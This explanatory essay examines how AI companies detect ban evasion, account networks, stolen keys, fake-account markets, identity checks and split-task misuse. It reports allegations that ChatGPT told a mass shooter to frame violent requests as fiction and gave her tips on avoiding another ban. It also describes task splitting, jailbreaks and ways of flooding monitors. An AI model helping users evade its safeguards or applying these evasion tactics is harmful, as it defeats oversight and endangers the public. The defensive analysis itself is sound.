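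Opening the second account may have taken no skill. The victims' lawyers said OpenAI tells users they can open a new account immediately with a different email address, according to the Daily Tribune's *OpenAI facing waves of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026).

O'Leary's letter does not specify when Van Rootselaar created the account or what she used it for. The account's contents were still not public in April, when Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) covered the lawsuits. OpenAI has said that she continued her conversations with ChatGPT on that account.

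In September the same magazine published an account of the shooter's chats without describing its sources. It alleged that ChatGPT had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction to get round its safeguards (Winnipeg Free Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). ChatGPT reportedly also gave her tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup, *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). She would have needed those tips only after the first ban, so she probably got them on the second account. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covered a further allegation in November, that ChatGPT had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories in the months before the attack. The timing fits the second account but doesn't establish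 which one she used.

Outsiders can't yet check any of this. OpenAI refused to give the chat history to the government of British Columbia, which is suing the company, and no court had tested the allegations as of September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The victims and their families have brought 37 claims of their own (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of claims because it thinks courts in British Columbia should hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The police have the transcripts, and the province's premier has suggested that a public inquiry may eventually release them.

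If the magazine's account is right, the ban changed how Van Rootselaar behaved. Before it, she wrote about gun violence plainly enough for software to flag it. Afterwards, she looked for ways to avoid another ban and used fiction as cover. That shift would have happened within a few months, and she would have learned from the ban that someone was watching.

Blocking the second account might not have prevented the attack. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT gave her anything she needed, and she could have turned to another chatbot or a search engine. She had also made an online game that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall, so her interest in such attacks didn't depend on ChatGPT. In its lawsuit, British Columbia instead argues that one call to the police could have prevented the killings. But if OpenAI had linked the accounts, it would at least have known that someone it had banned over gun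 violence had come back, which was a reason to look at her case again.

### People who return to Wikipedia

One attack can't show how people usually behave after a ban. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied a much larger group using Wikipedia's records of accounts that moderators had traced to the same user. They found 8,551 pairs, each a banned account and the replacement its owner opened after the ban. They used only the first pair from each group of connected accounts, so a few persistent people would not dominate the data.

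Banned users who later returned had been more restrained from the start than other banned users. Before their first ban, they were active for a median of about 18 days, compared with 4 hours for the others. They made 15 edits rather than three, on seven pages rather than one, and swore less. Moderators can quickly ban someone who registers an obscene username and defaces a page, but someone who has spent weeks quietly pushing a point of view is harder to spot and probably has more reason to come back.

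Half of the replacement accounts appeared within 4 days and 20 hours of the ban. They typically lasted three and a half days, much less than the originals, but made more edits per day. In 32% of the pairs, the replacement outlasted the original. The users behind these longer-lived accounts swore less than before and chose usernames less like their old ones, but their old and new accounts edited more of the same pages than those of less successful evaders.

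Niverthi and colleagues trained classifiers for several stages of this process.

| Task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a banned user will return | Other banned users | AUC 0.78 |
| Spot a replacement account after three edits | Harmless new accounts | AUC 0.85 |
| Recognise a replacement account once it has misbehaved | Other misbehaving accounts | AUC 0.90 |
| Match a replacement to the original account | About 50 recently banned accounts | MRR 0.97 |

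*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. For the matching task, the classifier ranked the banned accounts by how likely each was to be the original. The *mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, is the average over *N* replacement accounts of 1 divided by the position of the right answer:

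MRR = (1/*N*) ∑ 1/rank<sub>*i*</sub>

A first place counts as 1, a second place as a half and a third place as a third. For example, the score would be 0.97 if the right account came first 94 times in 100 and second the other six times. In the actual test, the right account was among the top five in 99% of cases.

These are strong results, but the same tasks would be harder for a company. A classifier with an AUC of 0.85 might catch 57% of evaders while wrongly flagging 10% of harmless newcomers. If one new account in 100 belongs to an evader, only about 5% of the accounts it flags will be evaders' accounts. Matching a new account to the right banned one also becomes harder as the number of banned accounts grows. Suppose a wrong account outranks the right one once in every thousand comparisons. The right account will come first about 95% of the time among 50 candidates, but about 100 wrong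 accounts will rank above it among 100,000.

The data also contain only people who were caught twice. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of evaders. If Wikipedia's moderators miss a similar share, some of the "other banned users" in the comparison had returned unnoticed. Anyone who came back with new interests and a new writing style would probably be among them. Moderators may also have connected some pairs because the accounts looked alike, which would make it less surprising that a classifier found them alike too. The 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect the evaders who hid best.

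Niverthi and colleagues did not use username similarity in their classifiers because evaders can easily change their names. They expected writing style to remain a useful signal for longer because it takes more mental effort to disguise. That advantage has probably shrunk since 2022, because a language model can now rewrite a message in another style within seconds. The subject of the message is harder to disguise, for the same reason that Wikipedia's evaders went back to the same pages.

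Earlier studies that Niverthi and colleagues cite found that a large share of banned users left the platform. But the people who return may be the ones a company most wants to keep out.

### Networks of accounts

Organised groups can open another account before they are banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using it on Claude.

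Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

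Banning a single account did almost nothing to stop such a network. But Anthropic connected many of the accounts and traced each campaign to a company, partly through *request metadata*, the technical information sent with a request.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and synchronised timing; metadata that led to particular researchers |
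| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Network addresses also helped, and in some cases other companies had seen the same groups on their own services. The content of the requests was also revealing, but only in bulk. Any customer might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but it is unusual for hundreds of accounts to send tens of thousands of variations on that request, all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a shift that unrelated customers would be unlikely to make together.

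Account cycling leaves traces that can link one account to another, and the number of possible links grows quickly with the number of accounts. Someone with *n* accounts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of accounts, and a company can find a link in any of them. If the company has an independent 10% chance of linking each pair, it will find at least one link 10% of the time with two accounts, 27% with three, and 99% with ten. The chances aren't actually independent, since someone who uses a fresh card for one account will often do so for the next. Even so, a group that needs thousands of accounts has many more opportunities to make a mistake than a person who needs two.

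Copying a model also takes an enormous number of answers, so these companies couldn't avoid creating a visible pattern. An attacker who needs only a few answers can spread them over a handful of accounts without generating enough traffic to stand out. Anthropic's success is good evidence that a company can find large commercial networks, but much weaker evidence that it can find someone like Van Rootselaar, who had one account before the ban and, as far as anyone has reported, one after it.

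Links between accounts can also implicate the wrong people. Two accounts with the same payment card and network address may belong to strangers who use the same reseller. The platform behind the blocked chikungunya request, for example, served dozens of scientists. A company can reasonably ban a reseller's whole network for breaking its rules, but it shouldn't assume that every customer had the same purpose.

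### Stolen accounts and keys

An attacker can avoid registration by using someone else's account, as phishers on Facebook did. On a chatbot service, an attacker can steal a password or an *API key*, a string of characters that lets a program use the model at the key owner's expense.

The name, payment card and history on a stolen account identify its owner, not the attacker using it. For example, an attacker who wants to hack a hospital might take over a nurse's account. If the company treats her two years of questions about shift rotas as evidence of good faith, the attacker benefits from her reputation. But if the company looks for sudden changes in how an account is used, as banks do, her history will make the attacker's requests for exploits stand out.

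This comparison is less useful for a busy API key. A software business's key may carry questions from thousands of customers, so a thief's requests could be a tiny part of the total. The business may notice nothing until the bill arrives, and a thief who wants only a few answers will barely change it.

To link a stolen account to the thief's other accounts, the company has to use signals that come from the thief himself, such as his device, his network address and the kind of help he asks for. These signals can fail if he works through the victim's own computer, as some phishers on Facebook have done.

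Banning a stolen account punishes its owner, while the thief can move on to another one. The company can usually do better by ending all active sessions and making the owner choose a new password or replace the key. The owner may also help the company spot the misuse, help it doesn't have when an attacker opens his own account. For example, a nurse who finds strange conversations in her history has good reason to report them.

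### What happens to a safety summary

A safety summary is useful only if it reaches the conversation in which the person is dangerous or in danger, and a ban can prevent that if the summary is tied to one account. OpenAI announced its summaries three months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. If they had existed in June 2025, a note about Van Rootselaar's interest in gun violence could have made ChatGPT more cautious in her later conversations on the same account. After the ban, she would have started on the second account without that note.

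It could avoid this by copying the summary to any new account it links to the old one. On Wikipedia, more than half of the replacement accounts appeared within a week, so even a summary kept for a week would often still exist when its subject returned. But some evaders waited much longer (the standard deviation was 255 days), and an attacker who knows that summaries expire can wait until theirs is gone.

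If someone spreads their activity over many accounts, each account may contain too little to justify a summary. A reseller's account combines requests from many customers. One may ask about painkillers, another about a hospital's login software and a third about a wedding speech. A summary that treated them as one person would be wrong about all three, and the model might offer a crisis line to the customer who asked about the speech.

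When an account is stolen, its summary can mislead ChatGPT about either the owner or the thief. The thief's activity may add a note about exploits to the nurse's account, so that she gets guarded answers after the thief has gone. Or the account may already contain a note about her distress, and ChatGPT might then treat the thief gently and look for signs of suicide rather than an attack.

Most people in distress have no reason to cycle through accounts, but they may still lose a summary by accident. The student, for instance, might forget her password and register again. Linking accounts would help her too, and a mistaken link would usually do little harm if it only made someone's answers more supportive.

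Mistakes become more serious when the summary describes a suspected attacker. Suppose a company compares each of a million new accounts with 100,000 banned ones. That makes 100 billion comparisons, so wrongly linking just one pair in ten million would create 10,000 false links. Some will connect people who share a home or office network, as Niverthi and colleagues warn can happen with network addresses. People wrongly banned this way need a way to appeal, but if the company explains which signal linked the accounts, real evaders can learn what to change next time.

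## What does a new identity cost, and can identity checks raise the price?

A company that can't reliably recognise returning banned users can still make new accounts harder to get. A text-message check usually adds only cents to the cost of an account. Checking identity documents adds more, but attackers can forge or borrow documents, and some honest users have none.

### Why one person can pose as many

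Computer scientists encountered this problem in networks with no central operator. Suppose ten computers each keep a copy of a file, so that a few dishonest operators can't corrupt it. The protection fails if one person secretly runs eight of the ten. Douceur named this kind of attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and proved that without a trusted authority to vouch for identity, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that large networks can't meet in practice.

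Without an authority, two strangers can prove that they are different people only by doing something that one person couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. Someone with 40 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as 40 participants. If the tests happen at different times, even someone with no extra power can pass as any number of participants by taking the tests one after another. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because if three members are enough to approve a newcomer, a group that controls three accepted identities can vouch for as many false ones as it likes.

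Websites test new users one at a time, so they need an authority to vouch for identities, and they usually rely on an outside one. A text-message code relies on phone companies, a card check on banks and a passport check on governments. Douceur warned that designers should keep this reliance in mind, because an apparently unrelated change can undermine the check. For example, one storage network told its members apart partly by their internet addresses. This depended on central control over addresses, which a proposed new standard would have loosened.

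*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority can stop these attacks only if it gives each person exactly one identity and cancels lost or stolen ones. Phone companies don't limit each person to one number, and an industry sells the surplus numbers.

### The price of a phone number

Many websites text a code to a new user's phone to check that a real person is registering. To get around this check, sellers receive the codes on thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and pass them on to paying customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, introduced an index of their prices in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms.

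The Cambridge researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. A program collects prices and stock levels from several of them every day. According to the *Methodology* of the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), the averages give more weight to prices at which more codes are for sale.

In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The average was $0.26 for American numbers, $0.10 for British ones and $0.08 for Russian ones. Prices also varied by platform, averaging $1.02 worldwide for WhatsApp and $0.10 for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

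The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show photo ID. But those rules protect a chatbot company only if attackers have to use a Japanese or Australian number. If the company accepts numbers from any country, an attacker in Tokyo can buy a British one for ten cents. An attacker therefore has to pay only the lowest price among the countries the company accepts.

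COTSI lists at least one AI company, OpenAI, among the platforms for which sellers offer codes. But an attacker may not need a code. OpenAI no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, and asks for one only when a developer creates a first API key, according to its *What does phone verification look like?* The phone check therefore adds nothing to the price of a new account for someone who only wants to chat.

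A working account also costs more than the listed price because some codes fail. The researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid the American average of $0.26 for every attempt, including failures, each success would cost $1.24 with the first seller and at most $0.29 with the second.

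Much of the price difference comes from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data showing that they belong to a business phone service, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. By blocking virtual numbers, a company can make fake accounts several times more expensive without asking most users for anything more, though the price only rises from cents to about a dollar.

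### Google's attempt to raise the price

Google had already tried to make fake accounts more expensive. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from underground sellers and examined another 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

The sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand phone-verified Google accounts, or about 9 to 50 cents each. A seller might charge only $8 per thousand for Yahoo accounts without phone verification, so the phone check did raise the price. All of the first 2,217 Google accounts worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. At that rate, a buyer who paid $85 for a thousand accounts would have 320 left, or about 27 cents per working account.

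Then the sellers found a way to get phone numbers almost free. An internet phone service gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. Sellers used each number to claim five more from Google Voice, Google's internet phone service, and registered five Google accounts with each of those. One solved puzzle produced 25 accounts, and workers would solve a thousand puzzles for 70 cents. Between October and January, this method accounted for 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled. Over the same period, the price of accounts fell by 30% to 40%, although sellers who charged more than $150 per thousand kept their prices the same.

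In January Google blocked internet phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA, and allowed only one account per number from other known internet phone services. It applied the same limit to numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Account prices returned to their earlier level.

The sellers adapted within three months. When the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts in April, 12% used numbers from the carrier behind the free service, down from 80%. Some numbers came from internet phone services the researchers had not seen before, and sellers were registering as many accounts per number as Google allowed. The new methods evidently cost the sellers more, since competition would otherwise have pushed prices down again. Google had brought the price back to its earlier level, but this added only a few cents per account and the trade continued.

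Google couldn't reject every carrier that sellers used, because blocking a large Indian phone company, for example, would mostly have kept out legitimate users. On the worst carrier, 41% of registrations were legitimate, and on the next seven the share was between 91% and 99%.

Thomas and colleagues also found that a company can use the market price of fake accounts to check its defenses, since it can't count the fake accounts it misses. A sudden fall in price suggests that sellers have found a cheaper way to create accounts, even if the company's own alarms show nothing unusual. AI companies could watch the price of their accounts in the same way.

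### What an attacker pays for a task

The price of one account matters less to an attacker than the price of finishing a task. If the task needs *R* requests, each account survives *s* requests before the company bans it, and each new account costs *p*, the attacker pays

cost = *p* × *R*/*s*,

with *R*/*s* rounded up to a whole number of accounts. Suppose a task needs 500 requests and an account survives 20. The attacker needs 25 accounts, which cost $7.50 at $0.30 each and $1,250 at $50 each. The sums below also show a much smaller task and a much larger one.

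| Requests needed | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.30 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $0.30 | $50 |
| 500 | 25 | $7.50 | $1,250 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | $1,500 | $250,000 |

Having to pay $7.50 would deter hardly anyone who is serious about a task. It wouldn't deter someone acting on impulse either, though the trouble of finding a seller might. A bill of $1,250 would deter many teenagers and curious people. If a $50 account survives 20 requests, each request costs $2.50, so the bill would also deter a spammer who earns less than that per request. It wouldn't deter a government or a gang that hopes for a $100,000 ransom.

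Better detection multiplies the effect of a higher price. If the company bans accounts after five requests instead of 20, the same task takes 100 accounts, which cost $30 at the lower price or $5,000 at the higher one. The two measures work best against operations that need many answers. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found copying Claude would have cost $7,200 or $1.2 million. Even $1.2 million might have been a reasonable price for a competitor's technology.

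If someone planning a biological attack needs only ten answers, a price of $50 per account adds just $50 to the project's cost. For such a person, a higher price matters mainly if it comes with a risk of being identified.

### Who has to show identification

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some users for identity documents. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check that unlocks advanced models and other features for developers. At first, each document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

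OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to one account or organisation. The applicant must have an original, physical government document, such as a passport or driving licence, and take a selfie if OpenAI asks for one. Under the earlier rule, someone with both a passport and a driving licence might have verified two organisations. The new rule is closer to Douceur's condition of one identity per person, but OpenAI can enforce it only when it notices that two documents belong to the same person.

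Some products require a business check, either in addition to a personal one or instead of it. OpenAI may compare a firm's details with official registration or tax records and ask for proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the firm. Banks run similar checks on their customers. OpenAI also made identity a factor in who may use its stronger cyber abilities (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

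Since January 2026, ChatGPT has used a model to estimate whether a user is a minor from signs such as how old the account is and when its owner is active. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can lift the resulting restrictions with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the region, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026).

Anthropic may ask for identification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). It also accepts business details from organisations. A company spokesman said the privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 concerned a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and who could appeal by proving their identity (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data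 from flagged Claude users*). The Miami Herald noted that the policy's wording is broader than that.

Identity checks can improve on relying on a user's unverified claims. The espionage group that told Claude it worked for legitimate security firms did not have to prove it. A business check would have required the group to name a real firm and show that it was authorized to act for that firm, which is harder than just making the claim.

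An identity check could also have made a difference at Tumbler Ridge. If OpenAI had tied Van Rootselaar's first account to her legal identity and required the same proof for a new one, it could have recognised her when she returned. She would have needed somebody else's identity to avoid recognition, and many people who would use a second email address would not go that far.

### Forged and borrowed identities

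A determined attacker can get past a document check in several ways. One is to use a virtual camera, a program that feeds a prepared video into the check in place of the phone's live video. The prepared video may be a *deepfake*, in which AI imitates a real person's face, or a stolen genuine recording. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, detected 165% more deepfakes than a year earlier, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026).

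That figure excludes fakes that passed, and part of the rise may be due to Entrust getting better at spotting them. Entrust also has a commercial interest in the problem. Government tests may give a more independent measure. The US Department of Homeland Security is extending its trials of remote identity checks to AI-made documents and deepfakes, as Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

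Better detection of fakes doesn't help when the document and the face are both real. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, resellers have recruited people in poorer countries to complete Anthropic's checks in person. The check establishes only that a real person was in front of the camera that day, so the reseller can then let someone else use the account.

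The trade in verified accounts is older than these AI checks. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese website that sells TikTok accounts that have apparently already passed the country's real-name check. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by the identity company Socure, which suggests that fraudsters use genuine identities to evade traditional checks.

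But identity checks can raise the price of an attack, because borrowed identities cost money. Scammers who can't pass customer checks on internet phone numbers pay resellers a premium for verified accounts, according to Commsrisk. The same probably happens with chatbots. Nobody has published a reliable price for a verified Claude account, but the Tom's Hardware article mentions an earlier black market in which iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. If a borrowed identity cost $30 and the account survived 20 requests, the 500-request task would cost $750. That is a hundred times what it would cost with $0.30 phone numbers, but an organised criminal could still afford it.

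Payment cards are a weaker barrier. A bank can normally trace a card to its owner, and shared cards helped Anthropic connect the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. However, Willison (2026) noted that resellers of AI access sometimes pay with stolen cards, which lead investigators to the victim, or use a card and have the payment reversed afterwards. Honest people may also have several cards, so accounts with different cards may still have the same owner.

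Even a perfect identity check would not show what a user intends. Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up a truck in Las Vegas, could presumably have passed one with his own documents. He planned to die, so knowing that police could trace his questions might not have deterred him. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases worked for real institutions, some of which might have vouched for them.

An identity check is more useful after a company has detected suspicious activity, because it makes a ban harder to escape and gives the police a name. An attacker who hopes to avoid arrest has to weigh that risk each time he asks a suspicious question under his own name. If he borrows an identity instead, the lender and the reseller who arranged it might both expose him.

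### What the checks cost honest users

People have good reasons to use a chatbot without giving their name. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may not want to leave a record he could find, and a dissident may fear the government that issued her passport. The tools that protect them often help attackers too. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), which followed 17,141 free disposable phone numbers for a year, notes that they let users protect their privacy but also let fraudsters get past security checks. A company that rejects these numbers turns away both groups.

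Document checks also create a valuable collection of personal data. Anthropic leaves users' documents and selfies with Persona, an outside company, and says that it doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use them to train models. It can view them through Persona when needed, for example to review an appeal. This arrangement limits the number of copies, but users still have to trust both companies and their security, and they can't replace their faces after a leak as they could a password or passport.

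Some people have no acceptable document. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse expired documents, temporary paper ones and digital driving licences, even if a government issued them. If 2% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users lacked an acceptable document, a universal check would shut out 18 million people. Those shut out would include refugees without papers who follow the rules, while an attacker might pay $30 to get past the same check.

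What someone loses by failing an identity check depends on what the check protects. A developer who fails OpenAI's organisation check is denied only the restricted models and features and can keep using what he already had. OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions, and its staff can't override a result, although some applicants can retry or appeal. For other identification requests, OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. Anthropic lets people who fail try again and then contact its staff.

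Companies can limit these burdens by asking for documents only when someone wants a riskier ability or has triggered an alarm, so most users never face a check. But most alarms about rare dangers are false, so most people who have to prove their identity after one will be innocent. A novelist whose murder plot triggers an alarm may get her account back by showing her passport, but the company can then connect her name to everything she writes there.

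## Can a record kept across conversations catch a task split into harmless parts?

Someone who keeps a single account can still hide a plan from a safeguard that judges each conversation separately. *Task splitting* means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, as the espionage group did when its software gave separate technical jobs to separate copies of Claude. In experiments, attackers who split a task often got help that models refused to give when asked for the whole task at once.

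A company can keep a record across conversations to catch split tasks. In tests, checks that used such records caught many more of these tasks than checks on single conversations did, but still missed a substantial share. How well this works depends largely on what the record contains.

### Intent and capability

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) argue that a company should keep any record of users' *intent* separate from any record of their *capability*. Intent covers what users reveal about their purpose, and capability covers what they have obtained, such as a working piece of code.

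A record of intent would list the intruder who claims that a hospital hired him as an authorised tester, but a record of capability would show that he has a working exploit, whatever he said about himself.

It is better to record the intent of the student who asks about painkillers than to list what she has obtained, because that list would look much like a nurse's.

A record of capability has the opposite weakness, because a real security tester obtains the same exploit as an intruder. Isak and Dressman therefore treat intent and capability as separate signals that a company can weigh differently. If the company merged them into one score, an attacker could use a good cover story to offset the evidence of what he had obtained.

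The record also covers only what the chatbot supplied. An attacker may find most of what he needs elsewhere and ask the chatbot for the one missing part. Livelsberger, the Las Vegas bomber, may have used ChatGPT in roughly this way.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues, who used the Las Vegas case as an example, tested how well detectors recognise the pieces of a split task. They had a small language model break up two kinds of questions: difficult ones that well-guarded models refuse, and ones that models answer freely. The detector had to classify each part by the kind of question it came from.

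Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf safety filter from Meta, barely beat chance on these parts, with an AUC of 0.60 (guessing gives 0.5). It scored 0.71 on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering a question it would normally refuse. Training the filter on a fifth of the examples raised its scores to 0.76 on split requests and 0.89 on jailbreaks. The test favoured the filter because the same small model had written the training and test examples. A real attacker's requests would probably resemble the training examples less closely.

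The researchers then gave the detector a user's history instead of a single request. The simplest method is to look at the latest 30 requests, but an attacker can push the revealing ones out of that set by asking harmless questions in between. If one request in 100 belongs to the plan, the latest 30 will include no requests from the plan about 74% of the time.

They instead scored every request for suspicion and kept the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old. A model then read these together and looked for a pattern. In the tests, each history contained between 10 and 400 requests. The trained filter improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger general model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious requests seems to help most when the model reading them can work out how they fit together.

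Harmless filler still raised false alarms for every detector that Brown and colleagues tried. The table shows the share of alarms that were false with each detector set to 90% recall.

| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Judging each request alone | Keeping the most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

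The saved requests made the detector much less sensitive to the amount of filler. But even in the best case, about four in five alarms were false, so a company could not safely ban people on this evidence alone.

The method also assumes that the pieces of a plan usually look more suspicious than the user's other requests. In a history of 400 requests, a piece has to rank in the top 7.5% to be among the 30. A dull but essential question may never rank that high, particularly if the user's job involves asking about alarming subjects.

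### Keeping a list of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, tracks what a chatbot has given each user, so it doesn't have to rank requests. Experts first list the components needed for each kind of attack. After every conversation, a language model reads only the chatbot's messages and marks which components they contain. Magnet adds these to a running inventory for the user and raises an alarm when the inventory contains a large enough share of any attack's components.

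Suppose, harmlessly, that the experts want to detect surprise parties. They decide that a party needs a guest list, a cake, an excuse to get someone out of the house, and decorations. The detector writes 1 for each component the chatbot has provided and 0 for each it hasn't, in that order. One woman has five conversations:

| What the chatbot provided | This conversation | Running inventory |
|---|---|---|
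| A tidy list of her brother's friends | 1000 | 1000 |
| Advice about a squeaky bicycle | 0000 | 1000 |
| A cake recipe for twenty people | 0100 | 1100 |
| The same recipe without nuts | 0100 | 1100 |
| An errand that takes two hours | 0010 | 1110 |

The inventory *V* combines the records *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on from each conversation:

*V* = *v*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *v*<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ *v*<sub>*n*</sub>

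The symbol ∨ means "or", so a position in *V* is 1 if it was 1 in any conversation. The bicycle and the second cake recipe leave *V* unchanged. If the threshold is three components out of four, the alarm goes off after the fifth conversation, although the woman has never mentioned a party. It would also go off for someone who was baking for a school fair, writing Christmas cards and sending her husband to the shops.

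Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless scenarios came from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. One of the two detectors judged each conversation separately, and the other kept a compressed history of the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of known attacks. They took the compressed-history design from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), which proposed keeping the most informative fragments of earlier sessions in a limited memory.

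All three detectors used the same language model for their judgements. Isak and Dressman describe the scenarios as balanced, and their percentages fit a set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. The following counts assume that split.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation judged separately | 75 | 44.6% | 3 | 96.2% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 72.0% | 7 | 94.5% |
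| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 | 95.5% |

Both ways of looking across conversations caught far more attacks than judging each conversation separately, which is strong evidence for keeping some kind of record. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed history, a difference that another sample could easily reverse, so the evidence that an inventory is the best kind of record is weak.

The high precision depends on half the scenarios being attacks. Magnet wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. If ten of 100,000 users were attackers and the same rates held, Magnet would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 3,600 other people.

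Isak and Dressman also tried to overwhelm the detectors. They write in their introduction that harmless conversations weakened the compressed history, but in their experiment, adding such conversations made little difference to any of the detectors. Copying the messages from one attack session 25 times had a clearer effect, reducing the compressed history's recall from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%.

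The compressed history kept working until there were 20 copies, enough for a single message to fill all 20 places in its memory. A company could partly fix this by deleting duplicates. Copies add nothing to Magnet's inventory, so its smaller decline probably came from inconsistent judgements by the model that reads the conversations.

Magnet can recognise only attacks whose components experts have already listed, so someone with a new method might collect everything he needs without adding anything to the inventory. Magnet's tests covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and a home-made incendiary weapon.

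The inventory is also permanent, so innocent coincidences build up. Suppose an ordinary user has a 5% chance each month of obtaining each of four components for unrelated reasons. The chance of having at least three is about 0.05% after one month but 67% after two years. Deleting old entries would reduce these false alarms, but a patient attacker could then wait for the entry for his first component to expire before asking for the last.

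### Raising the alarm at the right moment

A detector may recognise a split task, but at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (models that can use tools such as email). An alarm counted as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful action and before the attacker's goal was achieved.

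Most monitors separated split tasks from harmless ones well, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions gave a well-timed first alarm in only 33% to 50% of the harmful transcripts. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm can still stop an attack, but it gives a reviewer little evidence for deciding whether to ban the user.

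One comparison supports the case for recording capability. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the purpose of the tasks had an AUC of 0.96, and 17% of its first alarms on harmful transcripts were well timed. When Pramod and colleagues told a monitor with the same view to judge what the agent was doing, the AUC barely changed, at 0.95, but 43% of its first alarms were well timed.

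With most models, even the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step. A record of capability should leave these cases out because the user obtained nothing, though a record of intent might reasonably include them.

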